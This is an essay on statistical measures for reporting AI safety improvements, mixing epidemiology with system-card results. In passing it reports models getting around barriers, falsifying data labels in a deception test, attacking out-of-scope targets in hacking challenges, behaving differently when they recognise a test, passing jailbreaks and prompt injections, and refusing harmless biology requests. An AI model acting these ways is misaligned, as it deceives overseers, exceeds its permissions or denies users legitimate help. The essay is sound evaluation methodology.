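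In 2005 Keppel and colleagues, at the US National Center for Health Statistics, proposed that researchers comparing relative disparities across several health indicators should express all of them as adverse events. A report would give the share of children who have not had a vaccine, for example, rather than the share who have. Statistics on death and disease already count the bad outcome, so this convention makes vaccination and screening figures consistent with them. It also prevents an author from choosing whichever version gives the more convenient trend.

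The main objection is that a consistent rule can still mislead. Suppose vaccination rises from 80% to 95% in a richer group and from 63.4% to 87.4% in a poorer one, as in the middle rows of the table. The poorer group gained 24 points and the richer group 15. But under the convention the disparity grew, because poorer children were once 1.8 times as likely as richer children to be unvaccinated and are now 2.5 times as likely. Officials who judged the program by that ratio alone might cancel it, even though it had helped poorer children more.

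A relative ranking can also draw attention away from the largest problems. *Seven mistakes and potential solutions in epidemiology* gives death rates for men who had immigrated from the Indian subcontinent, with the rate in a standard population set at 100. Homicide ranked first at 341 but accounted for 21 deaths, while heart disease had a rate of 115 and accounted for 1,533 deaths.

The adverse outcome also isn't always obvious. Catheterization is invasive, so for a patient who doesn't need it, the referral is the adverse outcome. AI refusals have the same ambiguity. The convention works only after someone has decided which outcome is adverse for each kind of case.

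## Whether an improvement carries over to other prompts and users

A lab measures an improvement on its own prompts, but its customers have different prompts and failure rates. To predict how often the new model will fail in their own use, customers need to know how often the old one does. They also have to assume that some measure of the improvement stays the same when the failure rate changes, and the prediction depends heavily on which measure they pick.

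On OpenAI's test of whether a model tries to get around a barrier, the failure rate fell from 64% for Sol to 19% for Astra. Suppose Sol tries this in 5% of one company's runs and 90% of another's. The table shows the failure rate each company should expect from Astra if a given measure of the improvement carries over from the test.

| Measure assumed constant | Value on the test | Company where Sol fails in 5% of runs | Company where Sol fails in 90% of runs |
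|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate ratio | 0.30 | 1.5% | 26.7% |
| Odds ratio | 0.13 | 0.7% | 54.3% |
| Absolute difference | 45 points | Impossible | 45.0% |
| Success-rate ratio | 2.25 | Impossible | 77.5% |

The impossible entries would require Astra to succeed more than 100% of the time. For the company with the 90% failure rate, every measure gives a possible answer, but the answers range from 27% to 78%.

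Doctors make this kind of prediction all the time. Few trials are large enough to measure the risk for each type of patient, so a doctor estimates the patient's risk without treatment and then applies the effect from a published trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends using the risk ratio for this step. This method works only if the risk ratio is about the same for patients with different baseline risks.

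### Sheps's rule

Mindel Sheps asked whether to count the living or the dead, and answered that it depends on the direction of the effect. If an intervention lowers the risk of a bad outcome, we should count the people who suffer it and use the failure-rate ratio. If the intervention raises the risk, we should count the people who escape the outcome and use the success-rate ratio.

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, revived this rule and illustrated its effect with Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. An Israeli study reported that the vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient with a 1% risk without the vaccine, a doctor using that ratio would estimate a 3.2% risk with it. Multiplying the patient's 99% chance of avoiding myocarditis by the success-rate ratio, 0.999973, instead gives a risk of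 about 1.0027%. The extra risk is about 800 times as large by the first method, which might well lead the doctor to advise against the vaccine. The lower figure is more believable if the vaccine causes myocarditis in about 3 of every 100,000 people, whatever their other risks.

We often need both halves of Sheps's rule for AI releases, because they prevent some failures and cause others. OpenAI had an outside group, SecureBio, test whether its safeguards block dangerous biology requests without blocking harmless ones. Between Sol and Astra, the share of dangerous requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, and the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Under the rule, we would report the improvement as a failure-rate ratio of 0.51 and the deterioration as a success-rate ratio of 0.963.

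If Sol wrongly refused 10% of a research group's requests, multiplying by 4.7 predicts that Astra will wrongly refuse 47%, while the success-rate ratio predicts 13%. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, because requests that trigger refusals in one model tend to trigger them in the next.

A researcher who doesn't know in advance whether an intervention will help or harm can use a measure that switches between the two ratios. One version, published by Baker and Jackson in 2018, runs from −1 to 1. For an improvement, it is the failure-rate ratio minus 1, and for a deterioration, it is 1 minus the success-rate ratio. A fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% scores −0.5, and a rise from 2% to 4% scores about 0.02.

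### How a fix could remove a constant share of failures

Sheps's rule needs a reason to expect either ratio to stay constant. Huitfeldt and colleagues supply one with a simple causal model. Their example of a beneficial treatment is penicillin, which can prevent rheumatic fever in patients with a streptococcal throat infection. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. The old model fails on a share *p*₀ of cases. This baseline can differ between groups of users for any reason.
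2. The fix works only on cases with a certain feature, which Huitfeldt and colleagues call a switch. For penicillin, the switch might be a strain of bacteria that the drug can kill. A share *d* of cases have it.
3. The fix never causes a failure in a case that would have succeeded.
4. Cases that would have failed are neither more nor less likely than others to have the switch.

The fix therefore removes a share *d* of the failures, and the new failure rate is:

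*p*₁ = *p*₀ × (1 − *d*)

The failure-rate ratio is 1 − *d*, which doesn't depend on the baseline. If the switch is equally common in two groups, the ratio is the same in both, even if one group's baseline is 50% and the other's is 1%.

The argument for harmful changes is similar. Colnet and colleagues illustrate it with Russian roulette. If the gun has one bullet in six chambers, a player who would otherwise have survived the year has a 5/6 chance of surviving the game, so the success-rate ratio is 5/6 for everyone. The game raises the total risk of dying that year from 10% to 25% for some people and from 40% to 50% for others, depending on their risk from other causes. The failure-rate ratios are 2.5 and 1.25, so a researcher who used them would wrongly conclude that the gun is more dangerous to healthier people.

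We could also build a model in which a beneficial treatment has a constant success-rate ratio. For penicillin, the model would need patients who are certain to get rheumatic fever unless they take this particular drug, however well their immune systems work. Huitfeldt and colleagues think such switches are rare in biology and suggest that evolution is partly responsible. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so natural selection could not remove the genes that cause an allergy to it. But a gene that prevented every allergic reaction in people who don't take penicillin would have spread to everyone long ago.

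Software has no such history, and the case that is unlikely in medicine may be common in AI. Suppose an old model has a bug that makes it fail on every request with an attachment, and 10% of requests have an attachment. The new model is identical except that its developers removed the bug.

| Failure rate from other causes | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Failure-rate ratio | Success-rate ratio |
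|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 2% | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 37% | 30% | 0.81 | 1.11 |

Removing a bug is the reverse of adding one, so the success-rate ratio is constant here even though the change is an improvement. Sheps's rule would therefore mislead a lab that had removed a separate cause of failure, but it suits a lab that has added a protection, such as training a model to recognize attacks. A major release does both, so neither ratio is likely to be exactly constant.

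The rule also requires one side of the comparison to be a natural starting point. Sheps saw no basis for choosing a ratio without one, and Huitfeldt and colleagues give the difference between men and women as an example. Comparisons between different companies' models have the same problem. OpenAI announced that Astra caused unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a computer-use test. Neither is a repaired version of the other, so the switch model gives no reason to expect the same percentage on other tasks.

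### When the fix and the failures share causes

The main objection to the switch model is that the fourth step is often false, because whatever makes a case likely to fail may also affect whether the fix works. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge this for allergies. People who are prone to allergic reactions in general have a higher baseline risk and are also more likely to react to penicillin.

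Suppose an AI lab trains a model to resist familiar attacks, and it now blocks 95% of those that used to succeed but no additional unfamiliar ones. If 90% of the attacks that used to succeed on a public test were familiar, the failure-rate ratio is about 0.15. A bank with more skilled attackers might have a higher baseline failure rate, with familiar attacks making up only 30% of the successful ones. Its ratio would be about 0.72. Based on the public test, the bank would expect 85% fewer breaches, but it would get only 28% fewer.

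Huitfeldt and colleagues' remedy is to compare cases that are alike in whatever affects the response. In this example, the lab would report results for familiar and new attacks separately. When researchers can't measure the shared cause, they can calculate how large or small the effect could be under different assumptions about it. How well the remedy works depends on how well the lab understands why its fix works.

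The third step, that the fix never causes new failures, is even less plausible for a new AI model. Let *d* be the share of old failures that the new model avoids and *b* the share of old successes on which it fails. Then:

*p*₁ = *p*₀ × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*₀) × *b*

Suppose the new model avoids 90% of the old failures but fails on 1% of the cases that the old model handled correctly.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Failure-rate ratio | Odds ratio |
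|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.09 | 1.09 |

A lab that tested this model on difficult prompts could announce 89% fewer failures, while customers whose old model failed only 1% of the time would see slightly more failures than before. New failures matter more when the old model rarely fails, because there are few failures to fix and many successes that could become failures. Labs tend to test on hard prompts and customers tend to send easier ones, so this effect alone may often make the relative reductions in announcements too optimistic.

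In medicine, researchers usually can't measure *d* and *b* separately, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, define treatment effects with these two shares, but note that estimating them generally requires a strong assumption, such as the third step. An AI lab, however, can run both models on the same prompt and count how many failures became successes and how many successes became failures. It should run each model several times, since some of the changes will be random. Publishing both counts would give customers a much better basis for prediction than a single ratio.

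### The dispute over the odds ratio

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, proposed that medical researchers stop using the risk ratio, arguing that it mixes the strength of a treatment's effect with how common the outcome is. They wanted trials to report the odds ratio instead, which they said measures the strength alone. Readers could then combine the odds ratio with any baseline risk to get a risk or an absolute difference.

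Their mathematical argument uses an invented example about smoking. Suppose 77% of people with lung cancer smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. If we keep those two percentages fixed and raise the share of people who have lung cancer from 10% to 90%, the risk ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.1, while the odds ratio stays at 2.4.

The arithmetic is correct, but it can't show that real odds ratios are constant, because the two fixed percentages already determine the odds ratio. In *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), Xiao, Chu and colleagues call this reasoning circular. If the percentage of smokers among people with lung cancer changed as the disease became more common, the odds ratio could change too.

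Doi and colleagues also analyzed 140,620 trials from 14,960 Cochrane meta-analyses, which each combine the results of several trials. They found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. Among trials with similar odds ratios, the risk ratio was closer to 1 when the outcome was more common.

Neither result settles the matter. Both come from comparing trials regardless of which meta-analysis they belonged to, so the lack of an association doesn't show that any one treatment has the same odds ratio at different baselines. Once the odds ratio is fixed, the risk ratio must mathematically change with the baseline. Grouping the trials by risk ratio would have shown the odds ratio moving away from 1 instead.

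The choice of measure affects treatment decisions, as an example from Doi and colleagues shows. In a meta-analysis of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, the combined odds ratio for death from the disease was 0.64 and the combined risk ratio was 0.75. With a baseline risk of 5%, the odds ratio implies that doctors must treat 58 patients to prevent one death, and the risk ratio implies 80. (Doi and colleagues give a baseline of 10% for these two numbers, but the numbers fit 5%.) At least one of the two measures therefore predicts badly, but the calculation doesn't show which.

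The first published reply, *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?* by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, disputed the assumption that odds ratios carry over between baseline risks. It recommended modeling the risks in the treated and untreated groups as two related quantities. In a later response, Xiao and colleagues examined how odds ratios and risk ratios correlate with baseline risk in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses, and rejected the claim that odds ratios are portable.

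Doi's group held to its position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), but also recommended converting the final result into a risk ratio or risk difference so that people can interpret it, and supplied software for the conversion. The two sides are closer on how to present a result than their titles suggest, but they still disagree about which measure to hold constant before converting.

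Jonathan Deeks had already compared the measures in 2002, using a sample of 551 systematic reviews. On average, risk ratios and odds ratios varied less between trials than absolute differences did, and neither ratio was more consistent than the other. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had their greatest absolute benefit in the trials with the highest baseline risk. A constant failure-rate ratio would produce that pattern, so the result gives Sheps some support.

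It may also be that no measure stays constant across baseline risks. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, pointed out that researchers assume a constant risk ratio or odds ratio on purely empirical grounds. They proposed a curved relationship in which patients at moderate risk benefit most. A constant odds ratio also gives the largest reduction at moderate risk. With an odds ratio of 0.25, the failure rate falls by 3.7 percentage points from a baseline of 5%, by 30 points from 50%, and by 12 points from 95%.

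Instead of assuming that an effect is constant, researchers can estimate how it changes. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* describes the usual model, which is a straight line:

log-odds with treatment = *a* + *c* × log-odds without treatment

If the slope *c* is 1, the odds ratio is constant. A slope below 1 means the treatment reduces the odds by a larger factor when the baseline is high. Fitting the same equation to the logarithm of the failure rate tests whether the failure-rate ratio is constant.

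This method can mislead when trials are small. If the untreated group has more failures than usual by chance, the trial seems to have both a high baseline and an effective treatment. The estimated slope will then be too low, unless the statistical model allows for error in the measured baseline. An AI lab that plotted its relative reductions against the old model's failure rates would make the same mistake if its tests were small.

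### Constancy in the Astra system card

OpenAI's workplace tests provide a direct check, because OpenAI compared the same two models on them with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Measure, Sol to Astra | Without the policy (18.8% to 3.4%) | With the policy (8.0% to 3.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate ratio | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Odds ratio | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Log-odds difference | −1.88 | −1.03 |
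| Success-rate ratio | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Absolute difference | 15.4 points | 5.0 points |

None of the measures stays constant with and without the policy. A customer who knew only the results without the policy and Sol's 8.0% failure rate with it would have predicted a failure rate for Astra of 1.4% using the failure-rate ratio, or 1.3% using the odds ratio. The actual rate was 3.0%, more than twice either prediction. Using the success-rate ratio or the absolute difference, the customer would have predicted a success rate above 100%. On the log-odds scale, the slope between the two conditions is only 0.13, because Astra's failure rate barely changed when Sol's fell by more than half.

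The likely reason is that Astra's training and the confirmation policy prevent many of the same failures. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow such a policy, so Astra had less to gain from reading it. The policy's effect on other models supports this explanation.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Failure-rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
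| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The policy removed between 57% and 63% of failures for the three GPT-5.6 models, so predicting one model's result from another's would have worked fairly well. For Astra it removed only 12%, because the kind of failure that remained had changed. The low baseline doesn't explain the difference by itself, since under the switch model a fix can work just as well at a baseline of 3.4% as at 18.8%.

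Whether the improvement carried over also depended on the type of harm. Without the policy, Astra sent 87% fewer unauthorized messages to outsiders than Sol, and with the policy it sent 83% fewer. For unauthorized transactions, the reduction was 82% without the policy but only 42% with it. In an internal test of computer use, OpenAI found that Astra caused 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol. A customer could therefore find published reductions of 62.5%, 82% and 89% for the same two models on broadly similar work.

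OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks allows a second check, with five baselines between 41% and 94%.

| Type of attack | Failure rate, Sol to Astra | Failure-rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% to 2.7% | 0.029 | 0.0017 |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% to 1.8% | 0.020 | 0.0021 |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% to 5.3% | 0.068 | 0.015 |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% to 1.7% | 0.033 | 0.016 |
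| Cyber | 41.0% to 8.5% | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The highest failure-rate ratio is about 10 times the lowest, and the highest odds ratio is almost 80 times the lowest. The failure-rate ratio was more stable here, but it still varied far too much for accurate predictions. The categories differ in both subject and baseline, so we can't tell from the table which of the two caused the variation.

Even a 100% improvement may not carry over to other prompts. Astra never attacked a forbidden target in OpenAI's hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's failure rate thus ranged from 0% to 12% on tasks that a press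 release might well describe the same way.

Test results may also differ from real use because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognized the test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI compared the models only on tasks where neither had shown such signs, Astra received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. That is reassuring, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

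### Averaging over a different mix of prompts

A customer may have the same kinds of prompts as a lab, but in different proportions. The improvement for the whole mix then depends on how each measure averages, and the odds ratio averages badly, as it did in Cummings's hypothetical trial. Here is an example with two categories of prompts in equal numbers:

| Prompts | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Failure-rate ratio | Odds ratio |
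|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Easy | 5% | 1.3% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| All | 27.5% | 10.6% | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 in both categories but 0.31 for all prompts together, so the overall odds ratio is not a weighted average of the category odds ratios. The overall failure-rate ratio is a weighted average of the category ratios, weighted by each category's share of the old model's failures. Hard prompts accounted for 91% of those failures, so the overall ratio of 0.39 is close to the ratio of 0.40 for hard prompts.

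The gap between the odds ratio on each prompt and the overall odds ratio grows when failure rates differ more across prompts. Suppose the old model fails 99% of the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, and the new model has a quarter of the odds of failure on every prompt. The two failure rates fall to 96.1% and 0.25%, but the overall rate falls only from 50% to 48.2%, an odds ratio of 0.93. AI test results often follow this pattern because a model's errors cluster on certain prompts. A lab could accurately report that it had cut the odds of failure on each prompt by 75% even though customers would notice almost no difference.

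Huitfeldt and colleagues use this property to argue that the switch model can't produce a constant odds ratio. Suppose that equally common switches always gave two groups the same odds ratio. If we merged two such groups, the switches would be just as common in the merged group, so its odds ratio would have to be the same too. But as the table shows, merging groups with different baselines brings the odds ratio closer to 1. The odds ratio can therefore stay the same only if the groups start with the same failure rates or the fix has no effect. So a researcher who expects a constant odds ratio needs some reason other than an equal share of cases that respond to the fix. The argument doesn't prove that odds ratios never stay constant in practice.

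Colnet and colleagues studied what a researcher must know to carry an effect from one population to another. The researcher can carry over the failure rates with and without the treatment for each type of patient. This works for every measure, but the researcher has to account for everything that affects the risk and differs between the populations. Alternatively, the researcher can carry over only the effect for each type of patient. This may require less information, because the researcher can ignore features that change the risk but not the effect. However, it works only for measures where the overall effect is a weighted average of the effects for each type of patient, which excludes the odds ratio.

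Colnet and colleagues conclude that the absolute difference is the easiest measure to generalize. Its weights are simply each group's share of the population. In their data on blood-pressure drugs, the drugs prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 high-risk patients and 6 per 1,000 low-risk patients. In a population where 10% of patients are high-risk, they would prevent about 13 per 1,000:

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 6 = 13.4

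To average the failure-rate ratios, we would also need to know the baseline risk in each group.

This conclusion is consistent with the evidence that absolute differences vary more than ratios between trials, because Colnet and colleagues allow the difference to vary between groups, as it clearly does in the stroke data. They assume that high-risk patients in one population benefit as much as high-risk patients in another. That assumption is reasonable when the groups are narrow. It would fail for "hard prompts" if one company's hard prompts were much harder than another's.

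The most useful thing an AI lab can publish is both models' failure rates for each category of prompt. Customers can then weight the categories by their own use and compute any measure they want. This is Colnet and colleagues' first approach, and it doesn't require the lab to guess which measure is constant.

### When to work in log-odds

Log-odds are still a good scale for statistical models, even when they are a poor way to state the result. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* notes that models based on the logarithm of the risk ratio need explicit limits to keep every risk below 100%, while models based on log-odds don't.

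The simplest version for comparing two AI models on several benchmarks is:

log-odds of failure = baseline of the benchmark + *e* × (1 for the new model, 0 for the old)

Each benchmark has its own baseline, and *e* is the log-odds difference between the models, which this version assumes is the same on every benchmark. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* describes the equivalent model for medicine, with trials in place of benchmarks. That model treats the baselines as draws from a bell curve, so it has only three unknowns: the average baseline, the spread of the baselines and the effect. Statisticians call such models hierarchical because they describe both individual results and the differences between groups of results. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework applies hierarchical models to AI evaluations.

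Item-response models go down to the level of single questions. Educational testers developed them to compare students who had taken different exams. In a common version:

log-odds of success = *s* × (ability of the model − difficulty of the question)

The number *s* describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question if *s* is the same for all of them, and by different factors if *s* varies. Item-response models can account for one lab having used harder questions than another, as long as the tests share some questions or some tested models. Fluid Benchmarking (2025) uses an item-response model to choose questions that suit the ability of the model being tested.

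Whatever the model, a lab should convert the result back into failure rates for a stated mix of prompts. Suppose the estimated odds ratio is 0.25, and a customer's prompts are 90% easy and 10% hard, with the baselines in the earlier table:

1. Apply the odds ratio to each category separately. The failure rate falls from 5% to 1.3% on easy prompts and from 50% to 20% on hard ones.
2. Weight the categories by their share of use. The old rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, and the new one is 0.9 × 1.3% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.2%.
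3. Compute the measures from these two rates. The customer can expect 67% fewer failures, or about 63 fewer per 1,000 prompts.

Applying the odds ratio directly to the overall rate of 9.5% would give 2.6% instead of 3.2%. This shortcut makes the new model look safer than it is, for the same reason that odds ratios don't average. Quoting the 61% reduction from the test would also be wrong, because half of the test prompts were hard.

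Combining several benchmarks into one number is riskier, because the effect may differ between them. We can test this on the jailbreak results by leaving out the cyber category and predicting Astra's failure rate there from the other four categories. Astra actually failed on 8.5% of cyber attacks. If we average the log-odds differences from the other four categories and apply the result to Sol's 41% failure rate on cyber attacks, we predict 0.4%. If we average the logarithms of the failure-rate ratios instead, we predict 1.4%.

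A better hierarchical model would let the effect vary between benchmarks and estimate how much it varies. Its prediction for an untested category would then be a wide range instead of a misleadingly precise number. With only four or five categories, the width of that range would be uncertain too. A lab that wants a single headline figure can avoid much of this difficulty by averaging the failure rates, weighted by expected use, provided the benchmarks measure similar harms. An average of the failure rates for data leaks and offensive jokes would be hard to interpret on any scale.

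## Relative reductions and absolute numbers

Even if a relative reduction holds for every customer, it doesn't show how many failures the new model avoids. Medical researchers have long argued that the public needs absolute numbers as well as percentages, and they often cite a British warning about contraceptive pills.

### The 1995 pill warning

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, a newer type containing desogestrel or gestodene, doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. According to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, officials posted 190,000 letters on October 18 and planned a press notice for the next afternoon, by which time they expected most doctors to have heard. But broadcasters began calling at 9 a.m., so they moved the announcement to noon, in time for the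 lunchtime news.

The official estimates were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on older pills containing levonorgestrel and 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones. That is roughly 1 and 2 in 7,000, the figures in Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?*

The doubling was about right. EMEA's *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001), a review by the European medicines regulator, put the risk ratio between 1.5 and 2.0. A later study summarized by the Guttmacher Institute found a ratio of 1.9, with the same rates before and after the warning.

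Many women stopped taking the pill. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's *Risk Communication* reports that abortions rose by almost 9%, or 13,600, the following year, after several years of decline. Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances* reports 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales and about as many extra births.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the warning caused the rise. Rebecca Wood, who studied the figures for the Office for National Statistics, told The Independent only that the warning was "very likely" to have had some effect.

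*Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) provides stronger evidence. It compares the change in conceptions and abortions after October 1995 with the change after October 1994, which helps to separate the effect of the warning from the usual seasonal pattern. In the five months after the warning, conceptions were about 7% higher than expected and abortions about 9.5% higher (95% confidence interval 4% to 15%). The same comparison for October 1996 and October 1997, when there was no warning, showed no significant change.

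This is a preliminary working paper, but it makes a good case that the warning and the news coverage caused most of the rise in abortions. The share of the extra pregnancies that ended in abortion is less clear. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's figures imply more than half, while Del Bono and colleagues estimate about a quarter.

The evidence that the *percentage* caused the harm is even weaker. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer suggest that many women might have avoided unwanted pregnancies if they had known that the extra risk was only 3 in 20,000. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving some women the absolute figure and others the relative one. An emergency announcement about a dangerous pill might have frightened people whatever numbers it contained.

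Absolute numbers also don't show that the committee was wrong to act. About 1.5 million British women were taking the newer pills, according to Hansard (1996). An extra 15 clots per 100,000 women each year would mean 225 more clots a year. EMEA estimates that 1% to 2% of cases are fatal, so two to five of those women would die.

Clots occur in about 60 per 100,000 pregnancies, a higher risk than with either type of pill. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer count 26,000 additional conceptions, which would have led to about 16 clots. If even a tenth of the women on the newer pills switched to older ones, the warning prevented more clots than the extra pregnancies caused. The main harm was the unwanted pregnancies, which a comparison of clot rates would not include.

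### How the format changes people's judgment

Researchers have run experiments to test the effect that the pill warning suggested. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, combined 35 studies containing 83 comparisons between formats. It illustrates the formats with a drug that reduces the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%. The relative reduction is 50% and the absolute difference is 5 percentage points. The number needed to treat, which is how many people must take the drug for one of them to avoid a fracture, is 20.

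The review expresses each effect as a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of the answers. In this table, a positive number means the first format scored higher.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction and absolute difference | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
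| Relative reduction and number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute difference and number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

People thought the same benefit was larger and more persuasive when it was stated as a relative reduction than as an absolute difference, though they understood the two formats about equally well. The confidence interval for the difference in understanding runs from −0.39 to 0.43, so one format could still be moderately clearer than the other. Health professionals reacted much as consumers did. *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a review of 91 studies, concluded, however, that absolute differences give patients a more accurate picture. Both reviews found that people have trouble with the number needed to treat.

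Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards, so we can't tell from them how many women would have kept taking the pill if the warning had used absolute numbers.

The difference can be even larger when one version counts successes. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk*, researchers asked primary-care physicians to imagine being a 55-year-old woman. Of those who read that a drug would halve the risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, 68% would take it. Of those who read that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% would. The second version both counts successes and gives the two rates, so we can't tell which change mattered more. It also isn't obvious which group decided better, since someone who understands the numbers perfectly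 might still take a daily pill to lower a 2% risk of death to 1%.

Absolute numbers don't guarantee understanding, either. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* describes a treatment for gum disease that prevents a quarter of cases of multiple tooth loss, or half with antibiotics. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients lose several teeth, so the treatment prevents this in 1 or 2 patients in 100. Many dentists who saw percentages thought it would do so in 25 or 50. Those who saw absolute numbers did only slightly better, and most still answered incorrectly. A reader who made the same mistake with "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" would think that more than half of the old model's claims had been hallucinated.

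The safest format is probably a pair of counts with the same denominator. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) compared several ways of describing the benefits of statins and suggested that natural frequencies, such as "5 in 100 people", are likely to be the best.

### Cases per failure avoided

The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute difference in risk. *Basic Statistics for Clinicians*, by Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues, calculates it for two treatments for bleeding veins in the esophagus. Of 64 patients whose veins doctors tied off, 18 died (28.1%), compared with 29 of 65 who received injections instead (44.6%). The difference is 16.5 percentage points, so doctors would need to tie off the veins of about six patients, rather than give them injections, to save one life. If both death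 rates were half as high, the relative reduction would still be 37%, but doctors would need to treat about twelve patients.

For AI models, the equivalent is the number of cases per failure avoided:

cases per failure avoided = 1 / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

This table applies it to Sol and Astra. The second row comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo gave the models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data labels.

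| Test | Failure rate, Sol to Astra | Relative reduction | Cases per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around a barrier | 64% to 19% | 70% | 2.2 runs |
| Falsified labels, Apollo | 36% to 0.17% | 99.5% | 2.8 runs |
| Prompt injection, Gray Swan | 27.0% to 8.5% | 69% | 5.4 scenarios |
| Workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | 8.0% to 3.0% | 62.5% | 20 tasks |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI | 3.77% to 0.21% | 94% | 28 attacks |
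| Severity-3 flags in coding | 0.135% to 0.063% | 53% | 1,390 tasks |

The last column can't be used to rank the tests because it mixes different units, such as Gray Swan's scenarios of 15 attempts and OpenAI's single attacks. Jaeschke and colleagues make a similar point about time. Their figure of six patients is for an average of ten months and would be different over a week or a century.

The number needed to treat also doesn't show the baseline. One failure avoided per 20 cases could mean the failure rate fell from 10% to 5% or from 50% to 45%. Since people find the number hard to understand, it is probably more useful for a company's own planning than for an announcement.

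Absolute numbers are most valuable when an improvement has side effects. Jaeschke and colleagues imagine a treatment that causes severe side effects in 5% of patients and cuts the risk of a bad outcome by two thirds. If the risk falls from 60% to 20%, 40 patients in 100 benefit and 5 have severe side effects, a trade most people would accept. If it falls from 3% to 1%, 2 in 100 benefit and 5 still have severe side effects.

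Many AI safeguards also refuse some harmless requests. In SecureBio's biology tests, the share of dangerous requests that got through fell from 33.8% with Sol to 17.1% with Astra, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. These relative changes, a 49% decrease and a 370% increase, are hard to weigh against each other, but numbers of requests are easier to compare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests like those in the tests, and 1% of them are dangerous. Astra would stop about 17 more dangerous requests than Sol and refuse about 366 more harmless ones, or 22 extra refusals for each additional dangerous request stopped. If half of the requests were dangerous, there would be only about one extra refusal for every five additional dangerous requests stopped. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous answer could do.

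### The dispute over Covid-19 vaccines

*Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness* reports that in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial, 162 of 18,325 people who received a placebo developed the disease, compared with 8 of 18,198 who received the vaccine. The relative reduction was about 95%, which news reports repeated around the world. The absolute reduction was 0.84 percentage points, so preventing one case required vaccinating 119 people.

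Olliaro and colleagues pointed out this contrast in 2021 and argued that the public should see both figures. In *Outcome Reporting Bias in COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Clinical Trials*, Brown (2021) warned that omitting the absolute reduction could bias how people interpret the trials. He put the absolute reduction for Pfizer's vaccine at 0.7 percentage points, which implies a denominator of about 22,000 people per group instead of 18,000.

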